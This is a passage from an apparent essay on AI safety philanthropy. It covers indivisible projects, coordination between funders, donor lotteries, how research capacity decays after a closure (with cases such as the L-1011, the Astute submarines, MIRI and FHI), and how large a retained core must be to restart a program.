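Here ρ₁ is the largest amount by which any project's output can fall below what it would be if projects could be funded in fractions, ρ₂ is the same amount for the next worst project, and so on. The bound doesn't depend on the number of projects. With a single budget, m is 1 and only the worst project counts. For an all-or-nothing project, ρ is its full value. For the theory group it is less, because output falls furthest short at $1 million, where the group produces 1 unit instead of the 3.2 that a proportional share of its best performance would give. A funder with one budget and any number of such groups therefore loses at most 2.2 units, about a quarter of what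 one group produces at $2.5 million.

If projects are equally good and each costs $2 million, a funder with $100 million can pay for fifty and a funder with $6 million can pay for three. If an unexpected bill leaves each funder $100,000 short, both have to drop a project. The larger funder loses 2% of her results and the smaller one loses a third.

The theorem guarantees only that a good allocation exists, and Udell and Boyd show that spreading money evenly can be disastrous. If the larger funder had $99 million and gave each of her fifty projects $1.98 million, she would get nothing. Funding 49 in full would give her 49 projects' worth of results and leave $1 million over.

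### Why the order of projects matters

The theorem isn't enough to justify gradual reweighting. Suppose a funder could choose from fifty equally good projects for short timelines and fifty for long ones. If she put the chance of short timelines at 51%, every short-timeline project would be slightly better than every long-timeline one, so she should fund all fifty short-timeline projects before any of the others. Adding projects together has turned a lumpy returns curve into a nearly straight one, but with a straight line the best choice is still a corner solution, where all the money goes to one kind of work. She has a reason to fund both kinds only if returns diminish.

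Carl Shulman, who has written about how donors can take advantage of economies of scale, argues that lumpiness disappears when many projects and funders are added together. He accepts that a single project may have increasing returns at first, but says that a funder who works down a ranked list of varied opportunities gets less from each grant than from the one before. He adds that an extremely cost-effective opportunity can't absorb unlimited money at the same rate of return. Someone may be able to save a life for $100 today, but nobody could spend trillions of dollars at that price, because there aren't enough people to save.

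Suppose that in each scenario the second-best project is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. The table shows how many long-timeline projects each funder should support.

| Probability of short timelines | Funder with $100 million (50 projects) | Funder with $6 million (3 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 1 or 2 |
| 55% | 22 | 1 |
| 65% | 17 | 1 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 |
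| 90% | 5 | 0 |

The larger funder drops about one long-timeline project for every two percentage points of added confidence in short timelines, and keeps at least one until she is 98% sure. The smaller funder drops her only long-timeline project when she is 75% sure, which moves a third of her budget at once.

This works only if funders can tell which projects are best. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application when he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though he spent far more hours than the job required. If a funder had no idea which projects were better, each would have the same expected value to her, and she would be back to a straight line. Most funders can rank projects roughly, so their budgets should move faster than the table suggests.

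### When projects don't simply add up

Udell and Boyd assume that the value of each project doesn't depend on which others are funded, but in a research field it often does. Suppose alignment theory needs four groups at $2 million each so that they can check one another's work, a $3 million training program to supply them with researchers, and $1 million for a conference. If each part achieves little without the others, the funder is effectively deciding whether to fund a single $12 million project. Even with a budget of $100 million, she has to move 12% of it at a time.

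Politics has similar thresholds, since a bill one vote short doesn't become law. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticizes effective altruism research for assuming diminishing marginal returns and easy early gains, and connects this to the complaint that the movement neglects large institutions.

Each extra constraint also loosens the theorem's limit on losses. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont (2024), in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman*, give the example of an operator who must meet electricity demand in every period from plants that are either off or running above some minimum. Each period adds a constraint, but the limit is still useful because there are usually far more plants than periods. AI safety funders may have too few programs for it to help as much. A funder who plans five separate annual budgets for ten equal programs has five constraints, so in the worst case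 she could lose half the value of her portfolio. If she can move money freely between years, she has only one budget constraint, which is a good reason not to insist on spending the same amount every year.

Some programs are so large that funding many small projects alongside them doesn't smooth out total spending. Redwood Research's $36 million grant, for example, would commit more than a third of a $100 million budget in a single decision.

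A shortage of founders can hold back even a funder with plenty of money. When the funder with $100 million goes from 50% to 65%, she wants eight more short-timeline projects. If she can find competent founders for only three, she should keep five of the long-timeline projects she would otherwise have dropped, since they are still worth more than leaving $10 million unspent. Her budget will then shift less than her beliefs justify until she finds more founders.

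### Two funders waiting for each other

Having many funders should help too, because each can make a different all-or-nothing choice. But they can also get in one another's way.

Suppose two funders have $2 million each. Both think a theory group that needs $2 million would do $5 million worth of good. Each funder also has a second choice, which only she values and which does $1.50 of good per dollar. If both support the group, they split its cost and spend the rest on their second choices. Each cell shows the good done by the first funder's standards, then by the second's, in millions of dollars.

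| | Second funder supports the group | Second funder holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **First funder supports the group** | 6.5, 6.5 | 5, 8 |
| **First funder holds out** | 8, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each funder does better to hold out if the other will pay, and to pay if the other won't. Each therefore wants the other to think she won't pay, but if both hold out, both get their worst result. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same outcome, in which two donors give to their second-favorite charities and the favorite they share gets nothing. If neither funder knew the other's plans and both paid with the same probability, that probability would have to be 57% for neither to gain by changing it. The group would then go unfunded 18% of the time.

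GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a case from 2014. A donor privately told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treated parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million. If it had counted the gift toward that total, it would have steered $1 million of other people's money elsewhere, and the donor would have regretted speaking up. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two totals.

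One funder's exit can also end a program that the others still value. Suppose five funders each give the theory group $500,000 and could buy equally useful work elsewhere for $400,000 a unit. With $2.5 million, the group produces 8 units at about $313,000 each. If one funder leaves, the cost rises to $333,000 a unit, which is still below $400,000. If a second leaves, the group produces only 3 units with $1.5 million, at $500,000 each, and the remaining three funders should close it unless they can replace the missing money. Replacing it would be worthwhile because the cost would return to $313,000 a unit, but each funder would prefer that the other two pay.

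An organization with many donors can still have lumpy funding. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million in donations and $1.6 million in matching funds. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, nearly three times the fundraiser's total. If MIRI came to depend on gifts of that size and he stopped giving, its other donors would have to give several times as much to replace his.

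### Pledges and specialization

Conditional pledges, in which each funder promises money only if the others do too, work well when no funder can afford the program alone. They work less well for the two funders in the table, because each can still hope that the other will pledge the full amount.

Another remedy is for a large funder to commit first. The economist S. Nageeb Ali discussed this in GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). If the funder waits and fills whatever gap remains, smaller donors learn that their gifts only save the funder money, and they eventually give elsewhere. If the funder announces that it will pay a fixed share, smaller donors know how much is left for them to give. In 2015, GiveWell recommended this approach to Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz funds with Cari Tuna. According to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and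 giving now vs. later* (2015), the foundation stopped tying its grants to the size of each charity's gap in 2016.

Paying a fixed share is risky for a program with a minimum viable scale. Ali and GiveWell discussed a compromise in which the funder pays half the gap, waits, and then pays half of whatever remains. If a group needs $2 million and other donors give $400,000 during the wait, it ends up with $1.7 million, which may not be enough to operate. Ali and GiveWell also considered guaranteeing some percentage of the total, such as 80%. For a lumpy program, the funder should guarantee the minimum viable scale or offer no guarantee.

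Funders can avoid splitting by specializing. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment on GiveWell's 2014 post that one donor could fund the shared favorite while the other funded whatever they agreed was next best. A funder's best choice can then be the opposite of what it would be if she were alone. Suppose two funders have $2.5 million each, enough for one group at its most efficient size, and both put the chance of short timelines at 65%. Either one alone should fund the evaluators, for an expected 5.2 units, rather than the theorists, for 2.8. But once one funder has done so, another $2.5 million might add only three units to the evaluators' work, or about two in expectation. The other funder should therefore support the theorists, even though she thinks their scenario is less likely.

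### Donor lotteries

Shulman points out that small donors also can't justify spending hundreds of hours deciding where to give $1,000. That amount is too small to fund a new position or organization. A donor's budget is usually too small for diminishing returns to cancel out these advantages of a larger budget, so he proposed letting donors gamble for one.

In a donor lottery, a donor who contributes $1,000 gets a 1% chance to decide where $100,000 goes, so on average she still directs $1,000. If choosing well takes 100 hours, she spends one hour on average, because she only has to do the work if she wins.

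In the first lottery, which Paul Christiano backed with his own charitable account, eighteen people put in $45,650. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050, won in January 2017. Shulman suggested that small donors aim for pots of $50,000 to $500,000, because larger ones would run into diminishing returns. He also warned against gambling with money that a small organization relies on. A charity with a $50,000 budget would probably rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000.

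The lottery itself shrank after one funder left. A benefactor had guaranteed the pots, so they could be large even if few people entered. *Donor Lottery* lists a pot of $2 million in January 2023, but only $100,000 a year later and $200,000 in January 2025. In comments on *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2023), the organizers said that the benefactor hadn't left because of any problem with the lottery, and that they would like new backers so it could grow again. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) then announced that the organization would stop running the lottery, after 16 draws worth $4.7 million, and offered the software to anyone who wanted to take over.

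### Who still has to choose

Giving What We Can retired the lottery because the organization was running too many projects to do them well. It still thought many of the ten initiatives could do good. Its research team had only about one full-time equivalent, and it dropped a plan to evaluate another kind of charity to maintain the quality of the team's existing work. An organization of that size can't add a fraction of a project whenever its priorities shift.

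Individual careers are even harder to divide. A researcher who spent three days a week on evaluations and two on theory might fall behind in both. The funder with $5 million faces a similar choice, since each of her groups takes half her budget. Small donors do too, though donor lotteries can help them.

Lumpiness is much less of a problem for the field as a whole than for a single funder. The median technical safety group has five people, so closing one affects less than 1% of the roughly 630 people McAleese counted in 2025. But nobody allocates the whole field's budget, and many all-or-nothing choices add up to gradual change only if they are made at different times. Suppose twenty funders each support one evaluation group and one theory group, follow the same forecasts, and plan to drop theory at the same 74% threshold. A single piece of news could then lead them to close all twenty theory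 groups within a month. Each funder should therefore find out what the others plan to do before closing its theory group.

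## How quickly lapsed capacity decays and what rebuilding has cost

If the twenty funders all closed their theory groups and wanted them back two years later, how much they could build on would depend partly on how fast organizations lose what they have learned. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly in factories, and their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of a firm's experience every month. Weapons laboratories, a British shipyard and two closures in AI safety provide less precise evidence about groups whose knowledge is harder to measure.

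### Measuring what a factory forgets

Factories usually need less labor per unit as they build more units. T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that aircraft makers needed about 20% less each time their cumulative production doubled. Economists write this learning curve as

```
L = A·E^β
```

L is the labor needed for the next unit, E is the firm's experience, A is the labor needed when E is 1, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the firm learns. In the traditional version, E is the number of units the firm has ever built, so it can never fall.

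Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let experience fade:

```
E(this month) = δ·E(last month) + units built last month
```

Here δ is the share of experience that survives a month. To estimate it, an economist uses a factory's production dates to calculate how much experience the firm would have had under different values of δ, then chooses the δ and β that best predict the labor each unit took. The method needs uneven production because, if output is steady, a factory that learns at 20% per doubling and forgets nothing can look just like one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%.

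Argote and colleagues studied American shipyards in the Second World War and found that experience faded fast. kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At a constant rate within that range, the yards would have lost half their experience in 2.4 to 4.3 months.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 2000) uses unusually detailed data on the hours Lockheed's workers spent on each of 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labor per plane fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Labor per plane then rose, and kept rising after orders recovered, which the traditional learning curve can't explain. Adding δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, removed more than three-quarters of the unexplained variation.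 In Benkard's preferred version, which also allows for the introduction of a new model of the plane, δ is about 0.96, so 61% of the firm's experience survives a year and the half-life is 17 months.

Benkard estimates that each doubling of a firm's experience cuts the labor needed per plane by 35% to 40%. On these estimates, a year without production would raise labor per plane by roughly 36% to 43%, and a two-year halt would roughly double it.

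Lockheed could have lost skill even if no individual worker forgot anything, because it laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Aircraft makers' union contracts also let senior workers move into vacant jobs, so one opening could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

### Later estimates are mostly lower

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the wartime shipyard data from records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. Thompson's estimate of the yards' rate of forgetting was far lower than earlier ones, and the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month.

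Even the learning in the Liberty shipyards is in doubt. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) finds that productivity gains at Calship, one of the largest yards, coincided with more machinery per worker and lower quality, including ships more likely to develop dangerous fractures. An economist who credits experience with gains that came from new machinery will also misjudge how quickly that experience is lost.

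*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge to Benkard's result. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski looked at costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had once worked. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. Their model of strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes closely tracked the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had to use a proxy for parts shortages, but still found that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had estimated.

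The strike evidence is less reassuring for a funder than it looks, because strikers come back, and during these strikes the managers stayed and worked on the production line. These strikes resemble a theory group going on sabbatical more than one whose members have taken other jobs.

Studies of service organizations disagree about how quickly knowledge decays. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) found rapid forgetting in 36 pizza stores. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) found almost none over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. A theory group is more like the engineering firm, but that firm never closed, so the study doesn't show how much knowledge is lost when work stops.

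| Workplace | Monthly loss | Half-life | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards, first estimates | 15% to 25% | 2.4 to 4.3 months | 3% to 14% |
| Wartime shipyards, Thompson's range according to Hidalgo | 3% to 6% | 11 to 23 months | 48% to 69% |
| L-1011 factory, Benkard | 4% | 17 months | 61% |
| Architectural engineering firm | Virtually none | Too long to estimate | Nearly all |

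It is reasonable to assume that a manufacturer takes at least one to two years to lose half of its know-how. The first shipyard estimates haven't held up well enough to use for planning.

### Knowledge that documents don't carry

A theory group's papers may not preserve all of its knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, from tacit knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that perhaps nobody can.

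"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of nuclear weapons programs and on designers' recollections. It argues that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Developing them again would be closer to reinventing them than to following instructions.

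MacKenzie and Spinardi use the Manhattan Project as part of their case. Its physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

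The knowledge most at risk is how to judge whether a small change in an aging warhead matters. A designer who has seen full nuclear tests confirm or refute her predictions can base that judgment on experience her successors would lack.

Nobody has tested this prediction, though. No country has closed its weapons laboratories, waited for the designers to die and then tried to start again. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and kept its weapons in service for decades afterward, but its laboratories stayed open and staffed.

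The comparison may also understate how hard it would be to rebuild the theory group. A country rebuilding the bomb would at least know that bombs work. New theorists who took over an unfinished research agenda wouldn't know whether it could succeed, and they would have to decide how much to trust the people who started it.

### A submarine yard after a long gap

The Astute class of British nuclear submarines is a standard example of the delays and extra costs that can follow when capacity lapses. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, records that the first boat was 57 months late and that the contract was running £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

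Almost twenty years had passed since Britain designed its previous submarine class, the Vanguard. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Workers laid the last Vanguard keel in February 1993 and the first Astute keel in January 2001. In between, the yard took on surface ships, which kept some people employed but didn't exercise the skills needed to build submarines. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts that the ministry had planned to reuse were no longer available.

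In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, for help. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow. They set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings and taught the yard's staff newer construction methods. One of them eventually became the project's director.

But many of the problems had little to do with the gap. The ministry made GEC Marconi responsible for the design, though the company had never designed a submarine. GEC Marconi put its design team in Farnborough, far from the yard. The ministry cut its staff at Barrow from 50 to four. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. Payments depended on measures such as the volume of pipe installed, so workers fitted pipes before the design was complete and later had to rip them out.

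RAND doesn't divide the overrun among these causes, but the lapse in submarine design probably doesn't explain all of it. The American Ohio, Seawolf and Virginia programs also had overruns and delays, although the United States had kept designing submarines. Electric Boat had needed extensive changes to its own design software, so Barrow would probably have struggled with the software anyway. In 2007, inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule added £580 million to the contract price.

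However, the design began to make progress once experienced people arrived. This suggests that the gap mattered, but the ministry also renegotiated the contract and increased its oversight at around the same time. A guess is that the gap caused between a quarter and a half of the 57 months, or 14 to 28 months, though the evidence would allow a somewhat larger or smaller share.

RAND criticizes the ministry for never budgeting for the gap, but doesn't insist that Britain should have avoided one. A funder could likewise be right to close a program and still make an expensive mistake by assuming she could reopen it at the old price. An earlier RAND study, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), had advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low.

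Britain also stopped designing and building diesel submarines for about twenty years, then produced the Upholder class in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its industry had kept designing and building nuclear submarines throughout, which kept many of the relevant people doing similar work. The length of a gap may therefore matter less than what people do during it. In Benkard's data, only about 70% of Lockheed's experience carried over between two versions of the same airliner built in the same plants, which suggests that the work has to be very similar.

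### MIRI's Agent Foundations team

MIRI's case is the closest to the example funder's decision. MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013 and began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. In April 2024 it announced in its newsletter that public communication and policy change were now its top priority, and it ended the Agent Foundations team within a few months. It doesn't seem to have been short of money, since it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

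MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship, with its own restricted funding. They decided to part ways with the team instead because they had too little hope for its research to keep supporting it, though at least one staff member still thought the research did more good than harm.

One of the researchers, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that by August 2024 he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He was going back to research even though he had no funding yet.

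That lost time doesn't appear in any budget as a cost of closing. If each of the example funder's eight theorists lost six months of work because the group closed, then at $250,000 a year each, she would lose $1 million of research, as much as she paid to found the group. The theorists would lose some of that time before the closure, while she was still paying them.

Supporters set up a network called AFFINE, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members and received relatively little money. The researchers had no shared leader or agenda, and they kept applying for funding separately. AFFINE's organizers still hoped that someone would create a more structured organization for the researchers.

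Some of the people involved thought this was an improvement. Researchers who disagreed about what to study could each follow their own plan, and donors who disliked MIRI's politics could now support agent foundations. A MIRI employee later counted the team among MIRI's clear successes, because many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. Researchers can still use those ideas after the team's salaries stop.

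Most of the researchers' individual ability seems to have survived the first months, though they had less money and less time. They lost the arrangement that paid several of them to work on one subject without having to apply for grants. A funder who wanted to restore it soon would need a director and a budget more than she would need to train anyone. Rebuilding would be harder if the researchers had spent several years in other careers.

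### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied AI and other risks to humanity's survival. It closed in April 2024, after a much slower decline than the MIRI team's. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

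By then much of its work had moved. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Toby Ord went to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and Owain Evans went on to lead Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. Bostrom left Oxford and continued his research elsewhere.

AI governance lost little capacity when the institute closed, because it already had its own organization. The institute also gave philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers a place to spend years on questions that no department covered, which was more unusual. Its former members can't recreate that by each finding a good job elsewhere. A funder could pay for a new institute, but would have to persuade people who now lead their own groups to leave those groups.

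### How far these cases apply

Knowledge decays much more slowly in an individual than in a factory with high turnover. People who studied Spanish and then stopped using it lose a good deal in the first six years, but keep most of what remains for decades. A theorist who has spent two years on something else could probably resume her old work within months, though she may not want to.

The group's abilities can therefore decay even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose that each year after a closure, 30% of the former theorists still available for rehire become unavailable because they settle into another job, move away or lose interest. Of the original eight, the funder could rehire between five and six after one year and fewer than three after three years. The half-life is 23 months, similar to the slower factory estimates but for a different reason.

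Some of the knowledge a group loses by closing would have gone out of date even if it had stayed open. Lockheed changed its production methods very little, so nearly everything its workers learned stayed useful. But an evaluation team that closed in March 2025 would have had to replace many of its tests by now anyway, because AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could then. The funder's estimate of the cost of closing should include only what the team would have known had it kept going.

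The famous failures also make restarts look riskier than they are, because people have less reason to write about a program that restarts smoothly. If one restart in five goes badly, and people write up all the bad ones but only a tenth of the good ones, 71% of the published cases will be bad ones. The AI safety cases may instead make a lapse look less harmful than usual, because researchers from MIRI and FHI were well known and could find new positions more easily than the staff of an obscure three-person nonprofit.

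Recovery is sometimes quick. Aircraft costs returned to normal soon after strikes, and the fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund didn't have to start from nothing. In both cases the restarted operation could draw on people who already knew the work. Even the Astute program could borrow 100 such people from a company abroad.

### How long a restart would take

The ranges below are judgment-based estimates of how long a program takes to return to roughly its old pace after a funder commits the money.

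| Type of program | If most of the former staff return | If almost nobody returns |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking fund within an existing charity | 2 to 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Training program | 6 to 9 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Evaluation team or empirical lab | 4 to 9 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Theory group | 6 to 12 months | 2 to 4 years |

The figures for grantmaking are based mainly on the slow start that the Long-Term Future Fund's successor expected. A training program has to recruit mentors, take applications and run a cohort before it has trained anyone, which would take even its former staff more than half a year. A new lab needs time to hire and then perhaps six months to get a first result.

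The theory group has the widest range because it depends most on particular people. Newcomers to the fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modeled often took years to start publishing. Experienced mathematicians should be quicker, but they would first have to choose a topic and learn which approaches had failed. AI may help them catch up faster, but it probably won't shorten the search for a director.

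The two-year delay assumed earlier for the theory group is therefore too long if its researchers would come back, and at the short end of the range if they wouldn't. With a $1 million restart cost and a 10% annual chance of needing the group, the rule for keeping a core would justify spending $325,000 a year to avoid a nine-month delay and $1 million a year to avoid a three-year one. The core costs $750,000 a year, so the rule supports keeping it in the second case but not the first. Before closing the group, the funder should ask each theorist what they would do next and whether a new offer in two years would bring them back.

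## What a retained core has to contain and how large it must be

On the theory group's figures, a $750,000 core would spend $500,000 on a director, an office and accounts, leaving enough for only one researcher. A better core would keep only what the funder couldn't replace quickly and enough people to grow from.

### What a funder can store

She can test each of the group's assets by asking whether a capable newcomer could use it without talking to anyone who had worked there. Data and working code usually pass, as does a good list of open problems and failed attempts, which Nesov hopes future AIs could work from. A mathematician's sense of which conjecture to try next fails the test, as does the trust that leads an AI company to show someone its unreleased models.

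| What the group has | How to keep it | How the group loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Written agenda and failed attempts | Archive | Nobody wrote down the reasons |
| Code and data | Archive, with a yearly test run | Software changes, or AI models outgrow the tests |
| Legal entity | Annual filings, or a fiscal sponsor | Missed filings |
| Contacts | One person who stays in touch | People change jobs |
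| Research judgment | Choosing problems and seeing how they turn out | Years without doing so |
| Mentoring | At least one newcomer at a time | No newcomers |
| Relations with AI companies and governments | Work they find useful now | The people on either side leave |
| Credibility | Regular publications | Silence, or weak work |

The items in the first four rows cost little. Once a year, she could pay an outsider for a week to rerun the main code and explain the main open problem from the notes alone. If the outsider gets stuck, the former staff can probably still supply the missing information if she asks soon enough.

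The last four rows require people to keep doing research or policy work, even if they do less than before. A caretaker who only answers emails about old papers would keep the archive in order but would slowly become a worse judge of new ideas.

### How many people it takes to grow back

Suppose the funder wants a program to reach N people within T years, and its headcount can grow by a fraction g each year. The core, C, must then satisfy

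```
C ≥ N / (1 + g)^T
```

To reach fifty people in three years, a program needs a core of about 28 if it grows by 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety, or about 7 if it doubles every year.

Twenty-eight people out of fifty is too many to call a core. The 21% growth rate is for a whole field, and a single program can grow faster by hiring from the rest of the field. If 21% a year were the limit for a program, a core of seven would take ten years to reach fifty, and keeping it would make little sense for most AI safety work.

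The supply of mentors is one limit on g. MATS says it has supported 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors over four years, or roughly one fellow per mentor per year if every mentor served throughout. About 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If each experienced person in a program could bring in one newcomer a year and nearly all of them stayed, the program would almost double in a year. But a fellow who has just finished a few months of training can't yet train anyone else. If newcomers need two years before they can, a core of C people grows to 2C, 3C and then 5C in three annual rounds of hiring, instead of 2C, 4C and 8C.

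Hiring experienced people from neighboring fields works differently, because it adds a number of people that doesn't depend on the size of the core.

| How the program grows | Core needed for fifty people in three years |
|---|---|
| 21% a year | 28 |
| 21% a year, plus five experienced outsiders a year | 18 |
| Doubles every year | 7 |
| Each experienced person trains one newcomer a year, but newcomers can't train others for two years | 10 |
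| Doubles every year, plus three experienced outsiders a year | 4 |

A program that doubled every year and could also attract eight experienced outsiders a year wouldn't need a core, because it would grow from zero to more than fifty people in three years. Attracting that many experienced outsiders is more realistic for a lab that hires software engineers than for a theory group whose subject few people have studied.

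Money limits growth too. Fifty people at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, so the funder with $5 million couldn't pay for that program however fast it could grow. Her theory group only has to get back to eight researchers within two years. If it can double every year, it needs to retain two researchers. If it grows 21% a year, it needs to retain six. The $750,000 core, which has one researcher, would take three years to reach eight even if it doubled every year.

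Two researchers are still too few to protect the core against departures. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, there is a 36% chance that at least one will. With three, the chance of being left with fewer than two is only about 10%. The funder could pay for three by giving up the separate director and office and moving the core into a larger organization. If that organization charged 11% for indirect costs, the share that Apart budgeted, three researchers would cost about $840,000 a year.

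### CIFAR's bet on neural networks

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. By the early 2000s most computer scientists had given up on them. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded nonprofit, agreed to support a group of about 15 researchers who hadn't. Geoffrey Hinton led the program for its first ten years, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

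The budget was about C$10 million over ten years, or about C$67,000 a year for each of 15 people. That was too little to employ them, but they had jobs elsewhere. CIFAR reports that an earlier fellowship had let Hinton do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. The new program paid for the researchers to meet. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men’s Dreams*, LeCun recalls that they needed small workshops to develop ideas before publishing them, and Hinton says CIFAR gave them "something of a critical mass".

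The program also trained people early. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, describes a week-long summer school in 2005 with 28 places, nearly two for each founding member. The school still runs and has more than 2,700 alumni. The program also had to keep justifying itself. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

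In 2009 two of Hinton's students used deep neural networks to beat the existing technology for speech recognition. In 2012 he and two students did the same for image recognition, by a much larger margin. Companies then wanted to hire the researchers who had stayed in the field. Google bought Hinton's year-old startup in March 2013, and The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* describes an "exodus" of professors and students to American employers.

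Keeping such people in Canada later cost far more than supporting them had in 2004. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton lists about C$190 million raised for one new institute in Toronto, 19 times the CIFAR program's first ten-year budget. The institute planned to offer extra stipends because new PhDs in deep learning could earn $300,000 to $500,000 in industry. A funder who keeps a core should therefore expect its members to cost more to retain at about the time she needs them.

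### Tbilisi's phage researchers

The Eliava Institute in Georgia fared much worse. It studies bacteriophages (phages), viruses that kill bacteria. Soviet doctors kept using them to treat infections long after Western doctors had turned to antibiotics. Its *About us* says roughly 800 people once worked there, 120 of them in research. In the 1980s the institute made two tons of phage products twice a week and sold 80% of them to the Soviet military, according to Evergreen State College's *The Eliava Institute, Tbilisi, Georgia*.

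The institute lost that customer when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Georgia privatized much of its production. The remaining scientists made phages in their own labs for local doctors. Osborne (2000), in *A Stalinist Antibiotic Alternative*, found them virtually unpaid and using old beer and vodka bottles to hold agar, the jelly on which they grew bacteria. Phages need refrigeration, and power cuts had destroyed about half of the institute's collection. According to the website of Intralytix, an American phage company, researchers took phages home to their own refrigerators when the electricity failed in 1993.

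So even the phage collection, which looked easy to store, needed people to look after it. It couldn't have replaced the staff, who knew how to find new phages in places like sewage and could probably replace some of those they had lost.

Research recovered gradually after 1997, with grants from American, European and other international programs. In JAMnews' *When antibiotics fail*, the institute's director, Mzia Kutateladze, says it wouldn't have survived the 1990s without foreign money. The institute also began charging for laboratory diagnosis, phage products and treatment, and now receives patients from 84 countries. But the Eliava Institute's *Commercializing Science* (2017) reports that this income is too small to pay for a large expansion. Phage production never stopped, according to *Bacteriophage Therapy*, but it remains well below its Soviet level.

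### Did the cores cause the revivals?

Both revivals depended heavily on events outside the program. Neural networks needed much more computing power than researchers had in the 1990s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the field had to wait for graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also good at the arithmetic neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to classify cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says these chips can speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

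In his slides, Hinton credits Canadian research with setting off the AI revolution. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German researcher outside the CIFAR group, disputes this and told Bloomberg Businessweek that the Canadians were using his group's algorithms. Other researchers were training deep networks on graphics processors by 2010, so someone else would probably have shown that the method worked. A reasonable guess is that CIFAR's program brought the revival forward by a few years at most, which could still matter a great deal to a funder with a deadline.

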